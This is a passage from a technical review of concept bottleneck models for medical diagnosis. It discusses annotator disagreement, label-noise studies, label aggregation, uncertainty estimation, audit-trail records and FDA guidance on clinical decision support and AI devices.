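The count also can't show why the profiles conflict. The annotators may have been inconsistent. Nápoles and colleagues show a melanoma and a seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless, wart-like growth) with identical records that list only hairpin-shaped blood vessels. From the photographs, they suggest that the melanoma has irregular pigmentation and a different kind of vessel. If dermatologists confirmed this, correcting the labels would remove the conflict.

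The other possibility is that the labels are right and the concept list is too short. Some melanomas and pigmented Spitz naevi (a kind of benign mole) look alike on these criteria, so perfectly consistent annotators would give them the same profile. Telling them apart would require more information, such as another visible feature or the patient's age.

Nápoles and colleagues try to distinguish these explanations by the share of lesions in each profile that have the less common diagnosis. They treat a share below 0.2 as likely annotation noise, and take the average of 0.31 as a sign of genuine uncertainty. But the share depends heavily on the size of the profile. In a profile of two lesions, a single mistake produces a share of 0.5, and four of the five most ambiguous profiles they list have exactly two. A better test would ask several dermatologists to relabel the 306 images without seeing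 the diagnoses. If the new labels separated the melanomas from the other lesions, the original annotations were at fault. If the dermatologists agreed on identical profiles, the concept list is missing a feature that distinguishes the lesions.

Nápoles and colleagues instead remove the conflicts. Deleting all 306 conflicting images leaves 705 and raises the ceiling to 100 per cent, but discards more than half of the melanomas. Deleting only the harmless lesions in conflict leaves 841 images and keeps every melanoma. They report a ceiling of 83.2 per cent for this version, but that is the share of images kept (841 of 1,011). The ceiling is again 100 per cent, because each of the 50 affected profiles now contains only melanomas.

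They argue that contradictory examples should not be used for training because the bottleneck then has no well-defined output. This isn't a problem for a label predictor that returns a probability. If half the lesions with a certain profile are melanomas, 50 per cent is the right answer, and a dermatologist would want to know it. Training on the filtered data would make the model's predictions certain in exactly these cases. The filter also applies to the test images, so the best model's 90 per cent accuracy on the 705-image version was measured without the conflicting lesions, which a clinic can't exclude.

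### What wrong labels do in training

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the damage from label errors by adding errors on purpose. They used photographs of 200 bird species, labeled with 112 concepts, and photographs of 50 kinds of animals, labeled with 85 concepts. Before training, they flipped each yes-or-no concept label with a fixed probability, called the noise level, and replaced species labels at the same rate. Flipping only the concept labels did almost as much harm as changing both kinds of label.

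An independently trained model identified 74.3 per cent of the birds with clean labels, but only 4.0 per cent when the label noise was 40 per cent. The table also shows the noise levels in between and the results for joint training. Its kappa column converts each noise level to a kappa, to help compare it with agreement between real readers. If two annotators each flip the true value with probability $\gamma$, and the finding is present in half the images, their kappa is $(1-2\gamma)^2$.

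| Noise level | Equivalent kappa | Independent: species / concept accuracy | Joint: species / concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 57.7% / 93.8% | 75.2% / 85.9% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 50.3% / 91.6% | 69.2% / 78.4% |
| 30% | 0.16 | 23.3% / 89.1% | 59.8% / 67.6% |
| 40% | 0.04 | 4.0% / 85.4% | 50.1% / 57.3% |

The fall to 4.0 per cent thus occurs when annotators would agree on labels barely more often than by chance, well below the lowest agreement on any finding in CheXthought. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent is closer to the disagreement on lung lesions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum, and the independent model still loses 17 to 24 points at that level.

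Joint training seems more robust, but the model's low concept accuracy should worry a clinician. At 40 per cent noise, the jointly trained model still identifies half the birds, even though its concept predictions are little better than chance. Its activations must therefore carry information about the species that the concept names don't describe. A developer who checked only the final accuracy could miss how bad the labels were.

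Noise also limits how much corrections help. When the researchers replaced every concept with its true value, the model trained on clean labels reached 99.8 per cent, while the one trained with 40 per cent noise reached 53.1 per cent. The independent label predictor had also been trained on the flipped labels, so it could not reliably predict the right species even from correct concept values.

Label noise harmed some concepts much more than others. Park and colleagues call a concept *susceptible* if its accuracy falls by more than the average, and about 23 per cent of the concepts were susceptible. At 40 per cent noise, accuracy was 39.6 per cent for the susceptible concepts and 98.6 per cent for the others, although every label was equally likely to be flipped. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all susceptible.

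Park and colleagues suggest that the susceptible concepts are more ambiguous in meaning, or too rare to learn from noisy labels. The figures are also consistent with a model that predicts "absent" too often. Koh and colleagues' version of the bird data gives all birds of a species the same concept labels, so for a given species, a model with this bias would get most of the features that are present wrong and nearly all the absent ones right. The features a species has are also the most likely to influence its identification. A clinical encoder with this fault would miss findings that are present, and average concept accuracy would not reveal the problem.

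### Steadier training and targeted corrections

Park and colleagues propose two remedies. During training, they use *sharpness-aware minimization*, which looks for model weights $w$ that still work well after a small disturbance $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\varepsilon\| \le \rho} \; L(w + \varepsilon).$$

At each step, the procedure moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours learning patterns that many examples share over fitting individual wrong labels precisely. When the model is in use, a person corrects the concepts with activations closest to 0.5 first.

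At 20 per cent noise, the new training method raised species accuracy from 50.3 to 54.2 per cent. Ten corrections per bird raised it further to 85.1 per cent, compared with 65.6 per cent when the corrections were made in random order. At 40 per cent noise, accuracy with the new training method and ten corrections was 12.4 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the corrections, which always used the true values, and a clinician who shares the annotators' disagreements can't supply those values.

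### Why clinicians are not random noise

Clinicians disagree mostly about particular images and in a consistent direction, so a larger dataset doesn't cancel out the effect of their disagreement, as it would if labels were flipped at random across all images.

Suppose that radiologists at two hospitals each label half of a set of chest X-rays, and that 10 per cent of the X-rays at each hospital show only a faint haze. Hospital A counts faint haze as a lung opacity and hospital B does not. By either definition, only 5 per cent of all the labels are wrong. If those errors were random flips, an encoder with enough data would still put every X-ray on the correct side of 0.5, for the same reason that random noise did little harm in the tests by Schmalwasser and colleagues. But the two definitions split the faint-haze labels evenly, so the encoder returns about 0.5 for each of those X-rays, however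 many more the hospitals add.

The result is worse if the encoder can tell the hospitals apart, for example by a marker printed on the film. It can then fit all the labels by returning 1 for faint haze at hospital A and 0 at hospital B. Its concept accuracy is perfect, but the "lung opacity" activation now depends on the hospital. If hospital A also treats sicker patients, the label predictor can use this dependence to predict the diagnosis. The disagreement about the definition then causes leakage, even if the encoder was never trained on diagnoses.

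Correcting uncertain concepts first would not help, because every activation is close to 0 or 1. Park and colleagues also tested more structured noise, such as errors confined to a group of related concepts (the different wing colours, for example), and found similar damage. But none of their tests included an annotator who consistently applied a different definition.

### Learning from preferences

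Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, change the concept loss. They also identify a source of wrong labels unrelated to annotators. Developers often crop training images at random, which can remove the feature a label describes. On a chest X-ray, cropping could remove the base of the lung but leave the label "pleural effusion" unchanged.

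Their method comes from the training of language models, where people often judge which of two answers is better without claiming that either is correct. The ordinary concept loss treats the annotator's values $c$ as correct. The new loss assumes only that they are better than the model's own guess. For each image $x$, the model draws a set of yes-or-no values $c'$ at random from its predicted probabilities, and training minimises

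$$L_{CPO} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi(c \mid x)}{\pi_0(c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(c' \mid x)}{\pi_0(c' \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi(c \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the values $c$, and $\pi_0$ is a starting distribution, which cancels out if it is uniform. If the guess matches the annotator's values, the model learns nothing from that image.

For a single concept, let $p$ be the probability the model gives to the annotator's value. The ordinary loss moves the logit towards that value with a gradient of size $1-p$. The new loss applies this gradient only when the guess differs from the annotator's value, which happens with probability $1-p$, so the average gradient has size $(1-p)^2$.

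Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels disturb this gradient less than the ordinary one. However, the proof relies on this gradient being smaller, and halving the ordinary loss would also satisfy that condition. A wrong label can still have a large effect. If the model gives a spiculated margin a probability of 95 per cent and the annotator recorded none by mistake, the probability $p$ of the recorded label is 0.05, and the size of the gradient falls only from 0.95 to 0.90. The reduction is much greater for labels that the model already rates as likely. At $p = 0.8$, the size falls from 0.20 to 0.04.

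The new loss also changes what an activation means. If a share $q$ of readers would report a finding, the forces balance at an activation $a$ for which

$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

When 90 per cent of readers would report the finding, the activation settles at 0.75, so a clinician could not read it as the share of readers who would report the finding. The activation always settles on the majority's side of 0.5, which means the method cannot correct a definition that most annotators share.

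The new loss worked better in experiments than this analysis might suggest. On bird photographs with no added noise, it raised species accuracy from 75.3 to 80.0 per cent and concept AUC from 93.7 to 95.2 per cent. In a more realistic test, Penaloza and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of the labels that annotators were most confident about and 40 per cent of those they were least confident about. Species accuracy was then 79.3 per cent with the new loss and 73.3 per cent with the ordinary one. Results were less consistent on photographs of faces, where task accuracy rose from 28.3 to 31.0 per cent but concept AUC fell from 87.3 to 85.7 per cent. The experiments covered birds, animals and faces, but no clinical images.

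### Adding the guideline

A clinical guideline is a natural remedy when clinicians define a term differently, because it states what the term means and what follows from it. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses one in MedCBR, a system for breast ultrasound and mammography. The guideline is a ChatGPT paraphrase of the relevant parts of BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for breast imaging.

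For each training image, a vision-language model writes a short report from the image, the findings that the annotators marked as present, the diagnosis and the guideline. MedCBR then trains an image encoder to match each image to its report and, at the same time, to predict the concepts and the diagnosis. For a new patient, a separate language model writes an explanation from the predicted findings, the predicted probability of cancer and the guideline.

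The table gives the AUC for cancer with and without the guideline-based reports. The "bottleneck" version predicts cancer from the concepts, while MedCBR predicts it directly from the image features.

| Model | Ultrasound: without / with | Mammography: without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 91.8% / 92.0% | 81.8% / 83.1% |
| MedCBR | 93.6% / 94.2% | 83.2% / 84.0% |

The guideline improved performance by 0.2 to 1.3 points. For the bottleneck without the reports, the standard deviation between runs was 0.9 points on ultrasound and 1.0 on mammography, so only its gain on mammography exceeds that variation, and only slightly.

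The higher scores in the MedCBR row come from a model that isn't a concept bottleneck in the sense used here. Its diagnosis isn't computed from the named findings, so changing "spiculated margin" would not change the predicted probability of cancer. A language model is given the prediction and then writes an explanation to justify it.

The reports also probably do not repair wrong concept labels. The vision-language model starts from the annotators' findings, so a mistaken "irregular margin" can be copied into the report, and the concept loss still uses the original labels. Because the model is also given the diagnosis, it may describe a borderline margin as more suspicious when the patient has cancer. The encoder would then learn to associate that wording with the diagnosis as well as with the margin. The guideline can resolve disagreement about what "irregular" means only if the radiologists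 receive it before they label the images.

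## What should the audit trail record when clinicians disagree?

A written definition reduces disagreement but does not end it, so a developer still has to turn several readers' answers into one training value. The rule for doing this is part of the *reference standard*, the procedure and evidence that determine which values the developer treats as correct. The rule also determines whose judgement a concept activation predicts, such as one radiologist's or a panel's, because with enough data an encoder returns roughly the average label for images that look alike.

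### Three readers and one margin

Suppose that three radiologists examine a breast mass. Two call its margin irregular and the third does not. The model has one concept, "irregular margin", and its label predictor computes the log-odds of malignancy as $-2 + 3c$, so the probability is

$$\hat y = \sigma(-2 + 3c).$$

The table gives the value a perfectly trained encoder would return for a mass that looks the same and divides readers the same way.

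| Reference standard | $c$ | Probability | What the stored value no longer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dissenting reader alone | 0 | 0.12 | That two other readers disagreed |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0.73 | The size of the majority and the dissenter's answer |
| Average | 2/3 | 0.50 | Who gave which answer |
| Adjudication | 0 or 1 | 0.12 or 0.73 | The first answers and the reason for the final one |
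| A separate model of each reader | 1, 1 and 0 | 0.73, 0.73 and 0.12 | Nothing, as long as the three outputs stay separate |

The model's prediction can therefore move from 12 to 73 per cent without any radiologist changing her mind. The difference might be smaller in practice, because a label predictor trained on averages would learn different weights from one trained on majority votes.

There is a further option, which statisticians have used since 1979. *Latent truth* models assume that each image has one correct label and estimate it together with each reader's error rates. As the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out, these models put disagreement down to unreliable readers and not to ambiguous cases. If the two radiologists who said "irregular" are right 70 per cent of the time, the dissenter is right 95 per cent of the time, and half of all margins are irregular, the odds that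 this one is irregular are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\cdot\frac{0.7}{0.3}\cdot\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.29.$$

That is a probability of 0.22, which the label predictor turns into a 21 per cent chance of cancer. The result follows the dissenter rather than the majority, and nobody can check why without the estimated error rates.

Suppose the developer kept only the majority label, "irregular margin: 1". A reviewer who has the label predictor's weights can recompute the 73 per cent probability. But she can't tell whether the vote was three to none or two to one, so she doesn't know that one changed vote would have lowered the probability to 12 per cent. She also can't tell whether the dissenter clicked the wrong box, used a stricter definition or thought the image too blurred to judge, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

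An average preserves more than a majority label, but only if the developer also stores the number of readers, since 0.5 could mean one reader out of two or five out of ten. It is best to keep the individual labels, because a reviewer can calculate the majority or the average from them but can't recover them from either.

Adjudication is the exception, because the adjudicator's label can't be calculated from the first readers' labels. The adjudicator may also have seen evidence that the first readers hadn't, such as a biopsy result. If she called the margin "irregular" because the biopsy showed cancer, the encoder would learn some of the diagnosis as part of the margin concept.

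Majority votes also distort soft activations. If 60 per cent of radiologists would report a finding, training on averaged labels leads to an activation of 0.60. Training on the majority vote of three randomly chosen readers raises it to 0.65, and using eleven readers raises it to 0.75. A clinician who reads the activation as the share of colleagues who would report the finding is therefore wrong by an amount that depends on how many readers voted.

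### Does the choice matter in real data?

Scoring a model against one rater instead of a consensus may barely change its average score. *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026) evaluated a language model on 100 reports that two raters had annotated, first against their consensus and then against one rater chosen at random for each report. The model generally scored higher against the consensus, but the two scores were similar for most variables. This is reassuring only about averages, because a difference on a few disputed reports hardly affects a score over 100.

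Some datasets leave out disputed cases. For *MedicalBench* (2026), two annotators with medical training judged whether a hospital discharge summary was related to a given medical concept. The dataset excludes summary-concept pairs they disagreed on, unless adjudication resolved the disagreement. This makes the labels cleaner, but a score on them does not show how a model handles cases that divide clinicians.

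Aggregation can also attach a wrong label to a clear image. In the usual version of the bird data, every bird of a species has the same concept labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) found that these labels match the annotators' labels for individual photographs only about 82 to 84 per cent of the time. They can differ when, for example, a bird's pose hides a feature typical of its species. An encoder that described every photograph perfectly would therefore score no higher than that on concept accuracy. Removing annotations that people were unsure about hardly raised the rate of agreement.

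### CREDENCE: too little evidence or an ambiguous case

An activation of 0.67 may mean that readers split two to one, or that the encoder was trained on few margins like this one. More training data would fix a lack of examples but not a split among readers. Researchers call uncertainty from too little evidence *epistemic* and uncertainty from ambiguity in the case itself *aleatoric*.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, April 2026) presents CREDENCE, a model meant to measure epistemic uncertainty and ambiguity separately. A pretrained language network, left unchanged, converts a text into numbers. Five small concept predictors, or *heads*, then each estimate every concept. The heads differ in size and other settings so that they do not all make the same mistakes, and the variance between their estimates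 measures epistemic uncertainty. A separate output learns to predict ambiguity from cases in which annotators disagreed or answered "unknown".

The model also forms an interval from the lowest and highest of the five estimates and passes it through its linear label predictor. In the margin example, if the heads' estimates ran from 0.6 to 0.8, the log-odds would run from −0.2 to 0.4 and the probability of cancer from 45 to 60 per cent. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest collecting more data when the heads disagree, asking a person when the case is ambiguous, abstaining when both apply and automating the decision when neither does.

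The experiments use four text datasets, none clinical: restaurant reviews (CEBaB), comments labelled with emotions (GoEmotions), posts labelled for hate speech (HateXplain) and sentences labelled as positive or negative (SST-2). On the restaurant reviews, the ambiguity output correlated at 0.785 with the share of annotators who answered "unknown". The best alternative, an ensemble of five ordinary concept bottlenecks, reached 0.356. The correlation was lower on the hate-speech data (0.445 against 0.271) and weak on emotions (0.198 against 0.118). Variance between the heads predicted errors less well, with a correlation of 0.287 on the restaurant reviews, compared with 0.189 for the ensemble.

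### Does the separation hold?

The high correlation with disagreement comes mostly from training on disagreement. When Mukherjee and colleagues removed the ambiguity output, the correlation for restaurant reviews fell from 0.785 to 0.356. They argue that a model has to learn from human disagreement to predict it, but a substitute loss based on how far the concept predictions miss the labels still reached 0.523 without any record of disagreement. A hospital that kept only majority labels could therefore train CREDENCE's ambiguity output, though probably less well.

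An "unknown" answer also differs from a disagreement. Annotators answered "unknown" for 76 per cent of the labels about noise, probably because few reviews mention it. Three people who all answer "unknown" agree completely, but CREDENCE learns to rate the case as highly ambiguous. The reviews it rated as ambiguous averaged 4.2 words, compared with 12.1 for the others, which suggests that it often detects missing information. In radiology, a single ambiguity score would not distinguish a film that cuts off the base of the lung from a margin on which three experts disagree.

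In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's concept values with the annotators' values. Accuracy on the restaurant reviews rose by 18.7 points when they chose the most ambiguous concepts and by 6.4 points when they chose the concepts on which the heads disagreed most. They conclude that ambiguous concepts matter more to the output. But they report replacing the top five concepts, and this dataset has only four, so both strategies should have replaced the same values. The paper does not explain why the gains differ.

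The measure of epistemic uncertainty can miss errors because all five heads learn from the same labels and the same frozen network, so they can make the same mistake. If the labels for "lung opacity" depend on the hospital, every head may learn to detect the hospital's marker, and the variance between them would be low. The interval's width also depends on the number of heads. On the restaurant reviews, its average grew from 0.112 with five heads to 0.195 with twenty, although the reviews were no harder. CREDENCE's predictions were wrong 21 per cent of the time in the group it recommends automating.

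In a follow-up, *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) use one output for each kind of uncertainty and train the two with separate parameters and losses. They prove that neither loss changes the other output's parameters, but warn that this doesn't make the outputs meaningful, since they can still be correlated or uninformative. For their main results, they add a penalty that pushes the correlation between the two outputs towards zero. The table shows how well each output tracks its target with and without the penalty.

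| Text collection | With penalty: ambiguity / errors | Without penalty: ambiguity / errors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.74 / 0.35 | 0.36 / 0.02 |
| Hate speech | 0.68 / 0.33 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Emotions | 0.68 / 0.33 | 0.00 / −0.05 |

Without the penalty, the two outputs remain only weakly correlated, as intended, but they give a user little information about errors or ambiguity. The penalty may not explain the whole difference. The runs without it used a single random seed, and their accuracy on the restaurant reviews was 58.6 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent with the penalty, so other settings may have differed too.

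The epistemic output is also trained on the size of the model's errors, some of which come from ambiguity. Suppose a large dataset contains thousands of margins like the one above, each labelled by one random reader, and two thirds of the labels are "irregular". A perfect encoder returns 2/3 for all of them, and its average error is $2\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.44$. More data would not reduce this error, yet it would appear in the epistemic output as a lack of evidence. The two outputs are therefore separate in how they are trained, but much less clearly separate in what they mean. An audit trail can store both as model outputs, but they cannot replace the readers' labels.

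### Models that learn individual readers

The alternative is to predict what each reader would say. In *Let's agree to disagree*, Sudre, Gomez Anson and colleagues (2019) did this for small lesions on brain MRI. Six trained raters labelled 2,202 objects from 16 people as enlarged spaces around blood vessels, lacunes (small fluid-filled cavities), "undetermined" or "nothing". Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.47 to 0.92. The network had one branch for the consensus and one for each rater. Its loss kept the average of the six raters' predicted labels close to the predicted consensus.

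A network trained only on the consensus did not learn how the raters differed. One trained only on individual raters exaggerated the pattern of agreement among them and estimated the consensus poorly. Training on both worked best, although the test set came from only two people.

The combined model's predictions also suggested that two raters had labelled inconsistently, and when asked, both said they had undergone clinical retraining. Leaving them out improved the prediction of the consensus. This doesn't show that they were the worse raters, since their later labels may have been the best in the dataset. The inconsistency could be noticed only because each rater's labels were kept separately, and dates would be needed to tell which labels came before the retraining.

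Newer medical work continues in this direction, mostly for outlining structures in images. *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (2026) models each annotator's bias and variability separately from the image-based prediction. This can help a developer decide whether to spend a labelling budget on addressing differences between annotators or inconsistency within each annotator's own work. So far, each annotator's bias is the same for every image, so the method could represent a radiologist who always draws generous outlines but not one who does so only for faint lesions. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (2025) trains a network to predict from the photograph alone how well annotators' outlines will agree, and tests whether learning this alongside diagnosis improves diagnostic performance. Neither model uses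 a bottleneck of named findings.

A concept bottleneck that predicted how individual readers would label a concept could show a clinician that "two of three would call this irregular" and the diagnosis that follows from each answer. This would be difficult in practice. CheXthought has 47,297 repeated readings from 501 readers, or about 94 each, which is too few to learn how one person labels a rare finding. Also, the radiologist using the model will usually not be one of the readers it learned from.

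Modelling readers does not settle who is right either. On hate speech, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared training on majority labels, on label distributions and on separate annotators. None restored accuracy on disputed posts, and only calibration improved. Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 73.1 per cent had highlighted substantially the same words, so most had probably seen the same evidence but applied different thresholds. Radiologists who disagree about "enlarged" may also be applying different thresholds to the same evidence.

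### What to record about the model

A reviewer needs certain records to understand a disputed concept, regardless of which records the law requires. Some of these appear in published proposals for auditing other clinical software. Others follow from the concept bottleneck failures described so far, and the tables mark them as inferred.

| Record for the model | What a reviewer can learn from it | Basis |
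|---|---|---|
| Each concept's written definition, with versions and dates | Whether readers labelled under different meanings | Published for clinical rules, inferred for concepts |
| Each reader's label, including "cannot tell", with a code for the reader and the date | How the vote fell, and whether a reader's habits changed | Inferred |
| The rule for combining labels | Whose judgement the activation reproduces | Inferred |
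| Each adjudication, with the reason and the evidence available | Whether the diagnosis influenced the concept label | Inferred |
| Every changed label and excluded case | Whether accuracy rose because disputed cases disappeared | Inferred |

Derm7pt shows why exclusions belong here. Someone who received only the filtered version would not know that the conflicting images had existed.

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) published the idea of versioning in *ClinGuard*, a framework for software that coordinates care, for example by finding a patient a place in a nursing facility. ClinGuard ties every action to the versions of the rules and thresholds in force at the time. It also stores pointers to the source data, any conflicting evidence and the human reviewer's decision. Wu and colleagues demonstrated parts of it on stored hospital records, not in live care, and claim no safety benefit.

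### What to record about each decision

| Record for the decision | What a reviewer can learn from it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The image and the model version | Whether the same input gives the same output | Published |
| Every value the label predictor received, unrounded, including unnamed channels | What the output was computed from | Inferred |
| The thresholds in force | Why the model showed "present" or "absent" | Published |
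| Any correction: the old value, the number entered, by whom, when and why | Whether a person or the model supplied the finding | Published for the reviewer's decision, inferred for the numbers |
| The output before and after the correction | Whether the correction changed the diagnosis | Inferred |

Suppose the encoder returns 0.80 for an irregular margin, and the model predicts a 60 per cent probability of cancer. A radiologist judges the margin smooth and enters 0, and the probability falls to 12 per cent. If the system keeps only the final values, a reviewer sees a smooth margin and a low risk, and can't tell that the encoder had scored the margin as irregular. If the system records the original activation only as "present", a reviewer recomputing the first output would use $c = 1$ and get 73 per cent instead of 60. The number the radiologist enters also matters, as the breast ultrasound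 experiment showed.

*Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a readable trace. The software it describes tests genetic variants against a list of rules in order, and the first rule that applies decides the outcome. For one variant, the trace lists 13 tests that did not apply and a fourteenth that selected it. The trace also labels each test by the kind of evidence it uses, such as population genetics or clinical evidence, and the software can reject a rule that uses the wrong kind before processing any variants. This is a proof of concept in genomics, but a concept bottleneck model could use similar labels to record whether the encoder, a clinician or a measuring instrument supplied each finding.

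ClinGuard helps reveal tampering by storing in each entry a *hash* of the previous entry, a short code computed from that entry's contents. If someone alters an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Wu and colleagues note that hashes alone can't stop a person with privileged access from deleting entries at the end of the log.

### A complete record of an unfaithful concept

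None of this makes a concept label faithful. In the earlier mammogram example, the model's output for the woman with a scar rose from 2 to 99 per cent when a radiologist confirmed the spiculated margin. If the system logged both concept values, both outputs, the radiologist's name and the time, a reviewer could recompute everything but would still conclude that confirming the spiculation had revealed a probable cancer.

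The jump actually occurred because the correction erased hidden information, perhaps about calcium specks. No concept covers these specks, so the log omits them, however detailed it is. A matching hash confirms only that nobody has edited the entry since it was recorded. The detail may even do harm, because a precise and reproducible log makes the wrong explanation more convincing.

The log therefore needs to link each concept to its latest test results, including its own leakage score. This recommendation is also inferred, and no source here has tried it on clinical decisions. For the spiculation concept, the test that enters the model's own answers would have been enough, because rounding the activation to "present" causes the same jump. A reviewer who saw that result beside the entry would know to go back to the mammogram.

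## What can a concept bottleneck contribute to regulatory review?

Regulators usually judge a model before it has made any clinical decisions, using the documents and test results its manufacturer supplies. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices, including software. In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies do it for most devices that carry more than a low risk. Neither jurisdiction's rules require a concept bottleneck, so named findings can only serve as evidence that a model meets more general requirements.

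### Software that escapes device regulation

Some decision support software is not a medical device under US law and needs no FDA review. Congress created this exclusion in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on how it interprets the law. To qualify, software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
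2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, a radiology report or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version that FDA issued on 6 January. It is not binding, although the underlying statute is.

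A concept bottleneck model that reads medical images fails the first criterion, however readable its concepts are, although its purpose is close to what the fourth criterion describes. FDA (2026) counts X-rays, ultrasound, pathology slides and dermatology photographs as medical images. It counts making measurements, identifying abnormal structures and determining the size or shape of a suspected nodule as analysis. A concept encoder does this kind of analysis, so a program that displayed the ten knee findings and never computed a grade would still be a device. One of FDA's examples of a device is software that lists possible diagnoses from the size, shape and appearance of an abnormality in an image.

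In another example, the legal boundary falls almost exactly at the bottleneck. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a program that takes a radiologist's recorded findings and drafts a report summary with a diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. If the program also analyses the image to generate the findings, FDA oversees it as a device. In the notation used for the knee model, FDA may leave $f(c)$ unregulated when a radiologist supplies $c$, but it oversees $f(g(x))$. Selling the two parts as one product does not avoid this oversight, because FDA still assesses any device function in a product with several functions.

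Even the label predictor alone might count as a device. The program in FDA's example relies on published guidelines, and FDA would treat it as a device if nobody could verify that its information came from well-understood and accepted sources. Weights learned from one hospital's films might fail that test. FDA also lists two stroke programs as devices, partly because the decisions they support are time-critical, even though the programs start from a radiologist's reported findings.

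### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

The fourth criterion matters for concept bottlenecks that work from medical records rather than images or signals. FDA gives the example of software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and clearly stated its purpose and intended users. It is still a device because the clinician can't tell which items from the record it uses, learns too little about the development and validation data to judge whether the results apply to her patients, and can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

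A concept bottleneck with a linear label predictor could fix the last of these faults. For example, it might show that dense breast tissue added 0.8 to the score for extra imaging and that family history added 0.5. The manufacturer would still have to disclose the inputs and describe the data.

The remedy also depends on the concepts being faithful. FDA wants recommendations to rest on information that the professional can independently understand, and on inputs that omit nothing material. If the "dense breast tissue" activation also encoded an earlier biopsy, the clinician could confirm from the report that the tissue is dense, even though the biopsy had determined the recommendation. Replacing the concept activations with the model's own rounded predictions would expose this fault. FDA does not ask for this test, but a manufacturer that relies on concepts to meet the fourth criterion should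 submit the result.

FDA also recommends that the output identify missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs for the clinician. A concept list that uses zero both for findings that are absent and for findings nobody checked, as the knee data do, can't show which values are missing.

Clear concepts do not help if the clinician has no time to review them. FDA treats software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, from patient records and raises an alert. It would probably treat the early warning score that Havasi and colleagues predicted from hospital records the same way if a hospital used the score to trigger alerts.

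### What FDA asks about an AI device

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives the most detailed account of what FDA wants to see for software that is a device. It is still a draft, marked as not for implementation. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the final version on the second-priority list. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that FDA had moved it to the top-priority list for the following twelve months.

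In the draft, FDA describes the model as part of the device's mechanism of action and asks for enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent model. The details include the architecture, features, loss functions, parameters, thresholds, calibration, and any pretrained model and the data used to pretrain it. FDA also recommends a diagram when several models combine to produce the output.

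This request covers most of the choices that affect a concept bottleneck's faithfulness. The manufacturer would have to disclose whether it trained the two parts jointly, what value of $\lambda$ it used, whether the label predictor receives probabilities or yes-or-no values, and whether a side channel bypasses the concepts. A reviewer should also learn whether CLIP supplied the concept labels. But this part of the draft concerns what FDA's reviewers need to know, and a manufacturer could satisfy it with a model that no clinician could follow.

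The FDA defines a reference standard as the best available representative truth about the condition of each patient, case or record. It asks how the manufacturer established the standard, how uncertain it is, and what happened to equivocal or missing results. If clinicians set the standard, the submission should give the grading protocol, the number of clinicians and their qualifications, what data they saw, whether they were blinded, and how the manufacturer adjudicated their evaluations. A submission that included the knee data would have to explain the zeros entered for unscored findings.

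The draft ties the reference standard to the "clinical task", such as classifying a disease or outlining a structure. It leaves open whether an intermediate finding is a task of its own. If a device displays "irregular margin" to clinicians and lets them correct it, the finding should have its own standard, because a wrong value can mislead the clinician even when the diagnosis is right. The knee model would then need eleven reference standards, one for each finding and one for the grade, while an ordinary network needs only one. The extra standards would make a bottleneck model more expensive to submit, but they would also show a reviewer which findings rest on weak evidence.

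For each task, FDA asks how much clinicians differ from each other or from their own earlier answers, and whether that variability is within commonly accepted standards. Averaging agreement across concepts would hide the differences between them. For example, radiologists agree much more on pleural effusion than on lung opacity, so a reviewer might accept pleural effusion as a displayed finding but question lung opacity. FDA also recommends that annotators work without knowing each other's decisions.

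Under the draft, a manufacturer may clean its training data by removing incorrect or incomplete cases, but it should process test data only in ways that represent the data the device will receive in use. The filter that Nápoles and colleagues applied to skin lesions with conflicting diagnoses would therefore be hard to defend on the test images.

### Transparency as a matter of safe use

FDA's definition of transparency covers more than explaining individual outputs. In the draft, FDA defines it as ensuring that important information is "both accessible and functionally comprehensible", and connects it to how people use the device. The labelling should explain what the output means, how well the device performs in important subgroups and what its known limitations are. It should also explain any extra metrics or visualisations that give the output context, which would include a panel of concepts.

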